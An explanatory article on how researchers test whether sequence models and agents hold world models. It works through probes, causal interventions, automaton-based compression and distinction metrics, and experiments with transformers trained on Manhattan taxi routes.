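# Behavioral tests for world models in trained agents and sequence models

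## What a world model is, and two ways to look for one

A world model is an internal representation of an environment's states and how they change, which a system uses to predict or act. Engineers build world models into some programs. For example, a chess program that searches ahead has the rules of chess in its code. The disputed cases are neural networks with no built-in world model that were trained only to continue sequences or collect reward. Such a network may play legal chess or give good driving directions by using something like an internal board or street map, or by using many memorized patterns, and its answers can look the same either way.

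Researchers have two ways to find out whether a network has a world model. In a behavioral test, they use only the network's inputs and outputs, and change the circumstances to see what it does. The other way is to examine the network's internal activity. The psychologist Edward Tolman raised much the same question about rats in mazes in the 1940s.

### How the networks learn

A sequence model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next token given the tokens so far. A token is one unit of the sequence, which can be a move in a game record, or a word or part of a word in text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might be split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". During training, the network reads part of a sequence and assigns a probability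 to each possible next token. The learning algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network's connection weights to make that token more likely in future. This favors probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Williams points out that if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and people kept writing "Warsaw", "Warsaw" would remain the successful prediction.

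In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Model-based methods learn or use a separate predictor of what each action would lead to. Model-free methods do without this predictor and use experience to adjust either the policy directly or estimates of future reward, so a world model in a model-free agent would have to arise without being designed in.

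A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, such as a board position. The next state s′ follows a distribution p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state s and the action a, not on how that state came about. Often the system does not observe the state directly. For example, a chess model that reads only moves has to infer where the pieces are. When the observations don't determine the state, the best a system can have is a probability for each possible state, and this distribution is called a "belief state".

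Everything a network learns comes from its training distribution, which is the set of situations that appeared in training and how often each appeared. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike those situations.

### Structure and use

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes from the philosophical literature two conditions that a network must meet to count as having a world model. In plain words, they are structure and use. Structure means that the network's internal states can be paired with states of the environment so that changes in one match changes in the other. For example, if a step east leads from one street corner to the next, the token "east" should change the internal state paired with the first corner into the one paired with the second. Use means that the network's outputs depend on those internal states, and that it succeeds because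 they match the environment.

Structural matches are easy to find, and a match alone does not show that a system uses the structure. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's neural activity happen to match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The match would not explain how the frog catches flies. For Williams, use requires that later processing respond to the internal structure and that success at the task depend on how well that structure fits the thing in the world. Color words in language models show why he wants the second condition. When the models process these words, their internal states modestly match the arrangement of the colors themselves. But people write about similar colors in similar ways, so the network may be exploiting the statistics of the words, with the match to real colors as a by-product.

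*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that experimenters can test. The world, in state w, produces an input, which the network turns into activations z, the values of its internal units. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear one, maps z to a simplified description of w, such as the squares of a board or a robot's place on a floor plan. g must be simple because a complicated enough function could compute the description itself, and its success would not be evidence of a world model in the network.

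They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function computes the same description directly from the raw input, and "emergent" only if no equally simple function computes it from the output. It is "causal" if the description determines at least some aspect of the network's output.

This definition covers only states, with the effects of actions left to future work. A network could therefore meet it without representing how actions change those states, which is less than the structure condition requires. Correct behavior alone does not meet the definition. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that the table has a model of the game.

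Engineers sometimes build a world model into an agent. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber first trained a large network to predict an agent's environment in compressed form, then trained a small controller to act with its help. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes such explicit models from implicit ones, which are found in a network's learned representations. We know that an explicit model exists and where it is, but we can still ask how accurate it is.

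A summary of past inputs does not qualify as a world model either. The score sheet of a chess game determines the position, but someone has to replay the moves to find where a knight is. The "learned" condition likewise excludes a network that merely stores its inputs in compact form. For a smoothly changing system whose state has n dimensions, a theorem of Floris Takens implies that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity will usually contain a distorted but complete copy of the system's dynamics. A network that only kept its recent readings could therefore easily look as if it had reconstructed the system.

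Not everyone uses this definition. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term has no precise definition, and usage does vary. Zhu accepts any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. That includes a video predictor that ignores actions. Others would exclude it. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes researchers who consider predicting the result of an action the core of the concept.

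Melanie Mitchell requires still more of a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she uses an example from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which compares four ways to represent the solar system, from least to most capable. The first is a table of memorized answers. A map of the planets shows which is closest to the Sun, but not where they will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows their future positions. Only a simulator can work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Her own standard, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, requires a model to be abstract, take little work to use and adapt to new situations, such as the same game on a larger board.

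A world model can also be defined by an agent's behavior alone. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of goals, an algorithm can recover an approximation of the environment's transition rule from the agent's policy alone. The approximation improves as the agent gets better or its goals get harder. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from the latter is poorer. These are strong results about what information the policy contains, but they don't show how the network stores it. The premise is also demanding, because it requires competence across many goals and most trained agents have shown competence at only one.

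### One model on a small grid

A toy example shows what each kind of evidence involves. A walker starts in the center of a three-by-three grid. Each token is a step north, south, east or west, and a step off the grid is illegal. Experimenters train a sequence model on random legal walks of eight steps, giving it the steps but never the grid. The state is the walker's current cell.

The obvious score, how often the model's most likely next step is legal, is nearly useless here for detecting a world model. A step picked at random is legal about 71 percent of the time, and the rule "go back the way you came" always gives a legal step without any knowledge of the grid.

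A stricter test would check the probability the network assigns to every possible step. But there are only 6,144 legal eight-step walks, and even the rarest should appear about 48 times in a million random walks. A network trained on a million walks could in effect store a table of them all. The table and the grid give the same answers for any walk of up to eight steps, so more test walks of the same kind can't show which one the network has learned.

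There are about 1.6 billion walks of twenty steps, too many for the table, but a network can still rely on a shortcut, such as using only the last ten steps. After one step north and then five rounds of east and west, the walker is in the top row, where north is illegal. The last ten steps would be the same in any other row, so the network can't tell that north is illegal. A random walk from the center begins this way only about once in 31,000 tries, so a tester who wants to see the mistake has to write the walk by hand.

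Real networks take shortcuts too. Mitchell describes a classifier for photographs of skin lesions that did well on the kind of pictures it was trained on. In that collection, pictures with a ruler more often showed malignant lesions, and the network had learned to treat the ruler as a sign of malignancy. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would have confirmed its good score without revealing the shortcut.

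A behavioral test needs inputs for which the rival explanations predict different outputs. On the grid, "north, east" and "south, east, north, north" both end in the top right corner, where only south and west are legal. The experimenter feeds the model both histories and compares which moves it allows over the next several steps. A model that tracks the cell should treat the two histories alike and treat one that ends in another cell differently. Long hand-written walks like the shuttle above make the test harder. The experimenter needs access only to the model's output probabilities.

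A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a chosen fact, here the walker's cell, from a network's activations. The experimenter runs the model on many walks, records the activations after each, trains a linear classifier to name the cell, and tests it on fresh walks. High accuracy means that the activations contain the position in a form that is easy to read. By the conditions of Li and colleagues, this counts for less when the position is easy to get elsewhere, and on this grid both the input and the output supply it. The walker's column is the number of steps east minus the number of steps west, and the row works the same way, so a linear function of the raw input already gives the position. The output also identifies the position, because each of the nine cells has its own set of legal steps. On a four-by-four grid, the output no longer always does so, because the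 four inner cells all permit every step. A probe that tells those cells apart has found information that the correct next-step probabilities do not contain.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a real experiment of this kind. Its walkers had to reach a fixed endpoint after twenty steps, and small transformers (the network design behind current language models) learned to predict the next step from up to eight previous ones. In one version, obstacles gave three cells the same next-step probabilities but different probabilities for longer sequences of steps. Features that separate those cells still accounted for the activations after the first attention layer. Across the versions, position and elapsed time explained 86 to 99 percent of the variation in those activations. The transformers computed position by averaging their codes for the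 past steps, which is close to reading it off the input, so the finding would count somewhat less under the "learned" condition. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted the same walks equally well but mixed position with other information in their activations, so equal behavior did not guarantee the same internal layout. The experiment involved no change of distribution, so it doesn't show how either design would handle unfamiliar walks.

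A probe can read a position that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, experimenters perform a causal intervention, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, when the walker is in the top right corner, the experimenter subtracts the activation pattern for that corner and adds the pattern for the bottom left. If the model uses its internal position to predict, its favored steps should switch from south and west to north and east, although the input has not changed. A random edit of the same size should not produce that switch. If the probe reads the cell perfectly but the edit doesn't change the output, the network most likely stores the position without using it to predict, though the edit may instead have missed a second copy of the position in another layer.

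An early intervention of this sort used a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favorable text when they held the unit at one and unfavorable text when they held it at zero. Because the unit does not determine which character comes next, Li and colleagues count it as a causal model of the reviewer's mood but not a complete account of the output.

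## How to compare a sequence model with a finite automaton

An experimenter could choose revealing histories by hand on the three-by-three grid because there were only nine cells to tell apart. Larger environments need a procedure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for any environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. The experimenter takes two histories, works out which continuations the rules permit after each, and compares these with the continuations the model permits. This requires only the model's output probabilities, so it works for a sequence model of any design.

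### Automata and recovery

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a finite set of states with a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next token. Vafa and colleagues simplify this by having every illegal token lead to a single "reject" state with no way out, so a sequence is legal if it never reaches that state.

In one dropping game, players take turns dropping a disk into column 1 or column 2. Each column holds two disks, so the board is full and the game ends after four moves. A game is a string of column numbers, such as 1221. The state is the number of disks in each column, which gives nine states from (0, 0) to (2, 2), plus the reject state. A "1" takes the board from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and another "1" leads to the reject state because column 1 is full.

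The language accepted from a state q, written L(q), is the set of all non-empty sequences that are legal from q. The eight sequences legal from (1, 0) are 1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212 and 221. Let M(s) be the set of sequences that the model can generate with positive probability after the history s. The model recovers the DFA if, after every legal history s, it can generate every legal continuation and no illegal one, that is, if M(s) = L(q), where q is the state that s leads to.

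Vafa and colleagues prove that recovery is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, which means that after every legal history, the model gives positive probability to every legal next token and to no others. Recovery implies exact next-token prediction because a single token is itself a continuation. The converse holds because no transition leads out of the reject state, so a sequence is legal exactly when each token is legal at its turn. The model can generate a sequence exactly when it gives each token positive probability at its turn. A model with exact next-token prediction can therefore generate all the legal sequences and no others.

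The definition covers which tokens are possible and ignores how probable they are. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) adopts it but argues that a model could get the set of allowed tokens right without having learned the mechanism that moves the environment from one state to the next. This could happen when the training data come from agents with hidden intentions, because those intentions influence which actions appear.

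### Why a high next-token score proves little

Earlier work on chess and Othello models tested them one token at a time, which the equivalence seems to justify. The next-token test measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal. This is a much weaker standard than exact next-token prediction because it ignores every token except the top one and averages over positions, so failures in rare positions hardly lower the score.

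In the dropping game, a model that always fills column 1 before moving to column 2 scores 100 percent because its choice is legal in every unfinished game, yet it keeps no count of the disks in column 2. A blind model, which gives each column a probability of one half whatever has happened, scores about 81 percent without tracking the board. If we sample a move from it at each turn of a random legal game, the first two picks are always legal, the third is legal three times in four, and the fourth is legal half the time.

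A model that ignores the game does even better on a larger board. Vafa and colleagues use a seven-column version that they call cumulative Connect-4, in which players continue until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 percent. Any move is legal in those states, so this model's moves are legal in more than 99 percent of all states. A model can therefore predict next tokens almost perfectly and still be very far from recovering the automaton.

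### The boundary between two states

Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. So for any two different states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The shortest such continuation may be long, so detecting the difference can require testing more than the next token.

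If the two players have disks of different colors, the histories 12 and 21 lead to boards that look different. But the same moves are legal on both boards for the rest of the game, so the smallest automaton has one state for both histories. No test based on legal continuations can show whether a model tracks the colors.

Vafa and colleagues define two sets for a pair of states q₁ and q₂. The Myhill-Nerode interior contains the continuations that are legal from both. The Myhill-Nerode boundary from q₁ to q₂ contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at their last token.

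We can work out both sets for the small game. After the move "1" the board is (1, 0), and after the move "2" it is (0, 1). Both columns are open on each board, so the legal next moves are the same. The interior is {1, 2, 12, 21}. Column 2 has room for two more disks on (1, 0) but only one more on (0, 1). A continuation that is legal only from (1, 0) must therefore contain two 2s, so the candidates are 22, 122, 212 and 221. We exclude 221 because its first two moves, 22, already distinguish the boards. The boundary from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is {22, 122, 212}, and in the opposite direction it is {11, 211, 121}.

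The same thing happens on the four-by-four grid. The four inner cells all permit a step in any direction, but two steps north are legal only from the lower pair. In the seven-column game, distinguishing two states can take a much longer sequence. Vafa and colleagues show two boards with the same legal next moves, where the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves and the longest has 30.

### Precision, recall, distinction and compression

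A model has a boundary too. For two histories s₁ and s₂, it contains the continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, again cut at the first token that makes the difference. Vafa and colleagues compare this boundary, B_M, with the true one, B:

- boundary recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|
- boundary precision = |B_M ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B_M|

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and M(s₁) \ M(s₂) is everything in M(s₁) that is not in M(s₂). Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that actually separates the two states.

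The blind model accepts every sequence after "1" and every sequence after "2", so it finds none of the three boundary sequences and its recall is 0. Its precision is undefined because its own boundary is empty.

The model that fills column 1 first scores perfectly on the next-token test but poorly on recall and precision. After "1", it plays one more 1 and then only 2s. So it accepts 122 after "1" but rejects it after "2", where it would have to play 1 twice before any 2. It recovers one of the three boundary sequences, a recall of one third. Its own boundary is the single sequence 12, which it accepts after "1" and rejects after "2". The rules permit 12 in both cases, so its precision is 0.

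Distinction precision and distinction recall are the averages of these two quantities over many pairs of different states. To test sequence compression, the tester instead picks two histories that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both histories, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and to 0 otherwise.

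For example, 12 and 21 both lead to (1, 1). A model that always switches columns fails the compression check here, because it would accept only a 1 after 12 and only a 2 after 21. The blind model passes the check for every pair, because it accepts the same continuations after all histories. A model with no representation of the board would therefore get a perfect compression score, and only distinction recall detects the failure. Conversely, one taxi model scored at least 0.99 on both distinction measures but only 0.50 on compression, so it distinguished different states but often treated histories that led to the same state inconsistently.

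### Estimating the scores

The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length, so a large network can't be run on all of them. In the taxi experiments, a state is a pair of intersections, the current one and the destination. To estimate compression, Vafa and colleagues choose a random state and a length, then walk backward from the current intersection along two different random routes of that length. This produces two histories, s₁ and s₂, that end in the same state. The model generates 30 complete continuations after s₁, and they check whether it accepts every token of the same continuations after s₂. If it rejects any token, the pair scores 0.

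This procedure gives an upper bound on compression. Thirty samples can miss a continuation that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂, but they can't falsely find one, so adding samples can only lower a pair's score. For a model trained on shortest routes, the average score was 0.14 with 10 samples, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. These differences are within the sampling error, so the number of samples made little difference.

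In the map setting, the distinction test finds the true boundary by checking all continuations of five tokens and keeping the shortest openings that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. Longer limits reportedly gave similar results. The test again estimates the model's boundary from 30 samples, and the overall scores are averages over 1,000 random pairs of states.

Compression results depend heavily on the length of the continuations. The taxi model trained on random routes passed every compression check when the continuations were a single token long, and half of the checks when they were complete.

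### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold of 0.01. Without a threshold, every trained network would accept every sequence, as the blind model does, because a trained network gives every token some positive probability.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call this an "ad hoc probability threshold parameter" and test chess models without using one. Their concern is reasonable. Suppose two routes lead to the same place, and the model gives a legal turn probability 0.012 after one and 0.009 after the other. The model treats the two routes almost identically, but the pair fails because the threshold lies between the two probabilities.

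Vafa and colleagues had repeated their tests with other thresholds. These are the results for the taxi model trained on random routes:

| Acceptance threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The 0.46 differs from the 0.50 above because these runs had larger sampling errors. As the threshold falls, the model accepts more, and its scores move toward those of the blind model, with high compression and low recall. No threshold gives perfect scores on all three measures, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every setting.

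That is correct, but the size of the failure depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.0001, this model looks much closer to recovery than its usual compression score of 0.50 suggests. The conclusion about the model trained on shortest routes is more secure, because its distinction precision stayed at or below 0.38 and its distinction recall at or below 0.29 at all four thresholds.

They also tried acceptance rules that don't use a fixed probability. One accepts the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With p at 0.999, the random-route model scored 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both distinction measures. Another accepts a fixed number of top tokens, and the model's best compression score under it was 0.64. Scores under the fixed-number rule deserve little weight, because intersections differ in how many turns they permit, so even a perfect model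 would fail.

Any such rule also works poorly when the training data come from agents pursuing a goal. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a model trained to predict the moves of strong chess players cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since neither appear in the games. Similarly, a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give most legal turns a probability near zero, which would lower its distinction recall however accurate its map was. Compression is less affected because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

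### One bad continuation fails the pair

The compression check is also strict. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 tokens. If each token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, a pair would pass only about 8 percent of the time. With 17-move continuations and the same error rate, it would pass about 60 percent of the time.

Beckmann and colleagues examined this in the taxi model trained on random routes. Their rerun with the original code gave a compression score of 0.524, close to the published 0.50. They then took 60 pairs of twelve-move routes and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away.

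The median continuation grew from 17 moves to 85, but length alone does not explain the drop in score. When destinations were 31 to 45 moves away, the continuations were already 83 moves long and the score was still 0.700. Beyond that distance the model made more mistakes, and illegal moves rose from about one per thousand to about nine.

Beckmann and colleagues also read the model's position from its activations at the end of each route, before the continuation began. In 99.8 percent of cases they found the correct intersection after both routes. So a pair can fail even when the model has placed the end of both routes at the same intersection, because the model makes a mistake later, on the way to the destination. Such a model still fails the definition of recovery, which permits no illegal moves. But a low compression score is weak evidence for the natural interpretation, that the model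 represents one place as two.

Other measures give partial credit. In *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, Laufer and Kleinberg require a model to behave similarly, within a stated tolerance, after all histories that lead to the same state. After histories that lead to different states, its probabilities must differ by at least a stated amount on the continuations that the automaton treats differently. A small fluctuation around 0.01 then counts as a small error. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same two ideas to the network's neurons. For two prompts that lead to the same state, compression is the number of neurons active on both prompts divided by the number active on at least one. For prompts that lead to different states, distinction is one minus that ratio. These measures are also graded, but they require access to the activations,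 so they are not behavioral tests.

The strictness matters less when researchers use the score to compare two models under the same conditions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) does this with taxi rides. A standard transformer scored 100 percent on the next-token test but only 0.65 on compression. A transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 on compression.

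### The tester has to know the automaton

Vafa and colleagues say their main limitation is that they only consider DFAs. The tester needs the true rules to find the boundary between two states, and the environment must have finitely many states. A finite automaton cannot recognize a language of brackets nested to any depth, for example, because it would need a separate state for each possible number of open brackets. If the same action can lead to different states by chance, the outcome must appear as a token for the environment to be modeled as a DFA.

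The compression test requires less knowledge of the automaton than the distinction test. The tester only has to know that two histories lead to the same state, and doesn't need the full list of legal continuations, because the true boundary between such histories is always empty. Vafa and colleagues suspect that both ideas extend to richer environments, but leave this to future work. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the restriction by requiring only the set of legal next moves after each history, which a program can compute for chess without listing any states.

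Balogh and Jelasity also question recovery as a goal. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implies that no learner can infer every regular language (every set of sequences that a finite automaton can describe) exactly from sample sequences alone. They therefore test only soundness (never producing an illegal continuation of a legal sequence), which is learnable in theory under reasonable assumptions. But Gold's result doesn't rule out recovering a particular language, because it applies to a learner that must succeed on all of them. An Othello model trained on synthetic games came close, scoring at least 0.98 on all three of Vafa and colleagues' measures.

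## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues chose navigation as their main test because a street map is a finite automaton that anyone can look at. A navigation tool normally needs a map and a search algorithm. A sequence model that could recover the map from turn-by-turn directions would replace both, without anyone having to survey the streets. The researchers trained transformers on directions for millions of routes across Manhattan. The models gave excellent directions, but most failed when someone else chose a few of the turns.

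### The map and the three training sets

The rides come from New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission records for January to March 2014, which give the coordinates of each pickup and dropoff but not the driver's route. Vafa and colleagues therefore matched each point to the nearest intersection and generated the routes themselves. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labeled with one of eight compass directions. No two streets leave an intersection in the same direction, and a typical intersection has two legal exits.

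Each training sequence contains the origin, the destination, the directions in order and an end marker. The automaton has a state for each pair of current intersection and destination, about 21 million in total.

They built three training sets, all limited to routes of fewer than 100 directions:

- **Shortest paths.** For each taxi ride, they computed the shortest route between the two intersections. This gave 2.9 million sequences, or 120 million tokens.
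- **Noisy shortest paths.** They lengthened every street by a random amount, as traffic might, and computed the shortest routes again. Fifty such versions of the map gave 31 million sequences, or 1.7 billion tokens.
- **Random walks.** They started at a random intersection and took random legal streets for between 3 and 100 steps. The destination is simply the place where the walk ended. This gave 91 million sequences, or 4.7 billion tokens.

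The researchers trained two sizes of transformer on each training set, both using OpenAI's GPT-2 architecture. The smaller has 12 layers and 89.3 million parameters, and the larger has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each set, they kept the model that did better on held-out routes, which was the smaller one for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two.

### Good directions, poor compression

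The models then generated directions between pairs of intersections that had never appeared together in training, and 96 to 99 percent of the routes were valid. The shortest-path model, which was not trained on a map, found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

The usual measures also looked good. Nearly every top prediction was a legal turn, and a linear probe on the last layer usually identified the current intersection. The scores for compression and distinction were very different:

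| Training routes | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three trained models score the same on the next-token test, but the random-walk model does far better than the other two on the compression and distinction tests.

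The shortest-path model did worse on the compression test at intersections with more two-way streets. Vafa and colleagues don't explain why, but the strictness of the test may be the cause. More two-way streets mean more legal exits, so there are more turns whose probability can be above the threshold after one of the two histories and below it after the other.

### Drawing the map that the routes imply

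Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each model's directions imply. Their algorithm starts with all 4,580 intersections in their real places and no streets, then follows the model's routes one at a time. When a direction matches a real street, the algorithm draws that street. When no real street leaves the intersection in that direction, it adds a made-up one, ending at whichever nearby intersection lets the algorithm follow the route furthest.

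In the main version, an intersection can have at most four exits and a street can span at most half a mile. The algorithm gives up on a route if it needs a new street where there is no room for one, or if the route ends at the wrong place. Some sets of routes can't fit on any map. For example, if two routes start at the same corner and both go one step east but name different destinations, only one of them can be right.

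The procedure draws real streets whenever it can, which favors the model. Even so, the map it drew from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes looks little like Manhattan. Some streets are labeled "northwest" but run east, and others pass over the streets between their two ends like flyovers. Maps for the other two models were also incoherent, as were maps drawn with looser limits on exits and distance.

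A model with a perfect map might still make occasional random errors in its directions. To test whether such errors could explain the model's flawed map, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed a random direction in some of them, so that about 20 percent were faulty, the same share as the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes, so random errors at the model's rate don't explain its map.

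That error rate is far higher than the 1 to 4 percent in the earlier route test because the 6,400 routes ran between randomly chosen pairs of intersections, which are unlike the pairs in the training and test sets. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50,000 routes between more typical pairs. More than 95 percent of these were valid, but the resulting maps still contained impossible streets.

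The drawings are weaker evidence than they look, partly because false streets can keep the algorithm from drawing real ones. With the main limits, the algorithm rejected 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes, or 31 percent, although only about 20 percent were invalid. It must therefore have rejected hundreds of valid routes, most likely because invented streets had already used all four allowed exits at some intersections. When Vafa and colleagues allowed eight exits, the algorithm rejected 1,491 routes.

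The other is that the algorithm can represent an error only as a false street. Suppose a model had a perfect map but misjudged the car's position by six blocks. Its next turns would be legal from the wrong intersection, and the algorithm would draw a six-block street to reach that intersection. The control doesn't rule this out, because changing a single direction is different from losing track of the car's position. The drawings show that the model's routes don't fit any reasonable map, but not whether the error was in its map or in its estimate of the car's position.

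### Detours

For a driver, the practical question is what happens when the planned route is closed. In the detour test, the model receives an origin and a destination and gives directions one turn at a time. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the experimenters replace its choice with another legal turn. In a random detour they pick the replacement at random, and in an adversarial detour they use the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. They make sure that the car can still reach the destination within the 100-move limit. The table gives the share of rides that were valid:

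| Training routes | Detour type | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
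| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The scores at 1 percent are worse than they look. An average route in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 percent of such rides would have no detour. The shortest-path model completed 66 to 69 percent, so it seems to have failed on almost every ride with a detour.

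The random-walk model is much more robust to detours. It was trained on random turns, so its failures at a 75 percent detour rate need a different explanation. Its training data rarely included a car still far from its destination late in the ride, because each training walk ended at its stated destination. Frequent detours often put the car in that situation.

Beckmann and colleagues, who later reported an accurate map inside this model, reran the adversarial test at 75 percent. They stopped forcing turns once the car had just enough moves left to reach its destination. The model completed 63.1 percent of rides and made an illegal move on 25.6 percent, so illegal moves seem to explain most but not all of the failures. Forced turns did not disrupt the model's internal representations more than unforced ones. This suggests that the detours caused failures by leading the car into unfamiliar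 situations, where the model no longer tracked the car's position correctly.

### Why random walks helped

Vafa and colleagues concluded that a model can perform impressive tasks with an incoherent world model, and that this makes it fragile on slightly different tasks. They also warned against using such models to learn about the world in scientific domains, where nobody knows the true structure to check them against. They took the detour results as support for their measures, because the model with the best compression and distinction scores also handled detours best.

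They attribute the random-walk model's advantage to the variety of routes in its training data. A set of shortest paths has only one route for each origin and destination. The set never includes a car that has taken a wrong turn, so the model doesn't have to learn where such a car is or how to get it back on course. It can score well by learning which turns usually follow which, given the two endpoints. On a random walk, the next turn is unpredictable, so the best prediction spreads probability over the legal exits, which requires knowing the current intersection.

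The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model and trained on 39 times as many tokens, so the type of route may not be the only reason their results differ. The noisy shortest-path model was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model. Yet its compression score was no better than the shortest-path model's, and it was just as fragile. Its training routes varied, but each was still an efficient way to reach its destination. The kind of route in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the size of the model or the number of tokens.

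This also limits what the poor scores show about transformers in general. The shortest-path model's training didn't require it to recover from detours, so its failure may reflect missing examples as much as a tendency to learn bad maps.

### Training the model to predict its own next state

Other researchers have since used the benchmark to compare training objectives. A transformer can look back at any earlier token when predicting the next one, so ordinary training doesn't force it to keep a running summary of where the car is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, first posted in November 2025, tests a training objective meant to make the model keep one.

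They added a small second network that operates only during training. It receives the transformer's final-layer activations after t tokens, hₜ, together with the next token xₜ₊₁, and predicts the activations that will follow:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training reduces both the usual next-token error and the difference between this prediction and the real hₜ₊₁. To make hₜ₊₁ predictable, the transformer has to include in hₜ the information needed to compute the next summary.

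They prove that if both kinds of prediction become exact, hₜ contains everything in the history that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. This is because we can compute the probabilities for the next token from hₜ. Given that token, the second network gives hₜ₊₁, from which we can compute the probabilities for the token after it, and so on to the end.

The theorem guarantees that hₜ contains enough information, but not that it excludes unnecessary information. A vector that recorded the entire route would also satisfy the theorem, yet it would differ for two routes to the same corner. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the method makes a model treat such routes alike.

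The researchers trained four transformers on the random-walk data. Besides ordinary training and their own method, they tested two objectives that make the model predict eight further tokens beyond the next one, either separately or jointly. They used random detours at 75 percent of turns:

| Training objective | Valid routes without detours | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
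| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Further tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Further tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Own next state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The new method has the best compression score. Its reconstructed map has fewer false streets, and most of those are local. On detours, it performs only as well as predicting further tokens separately.

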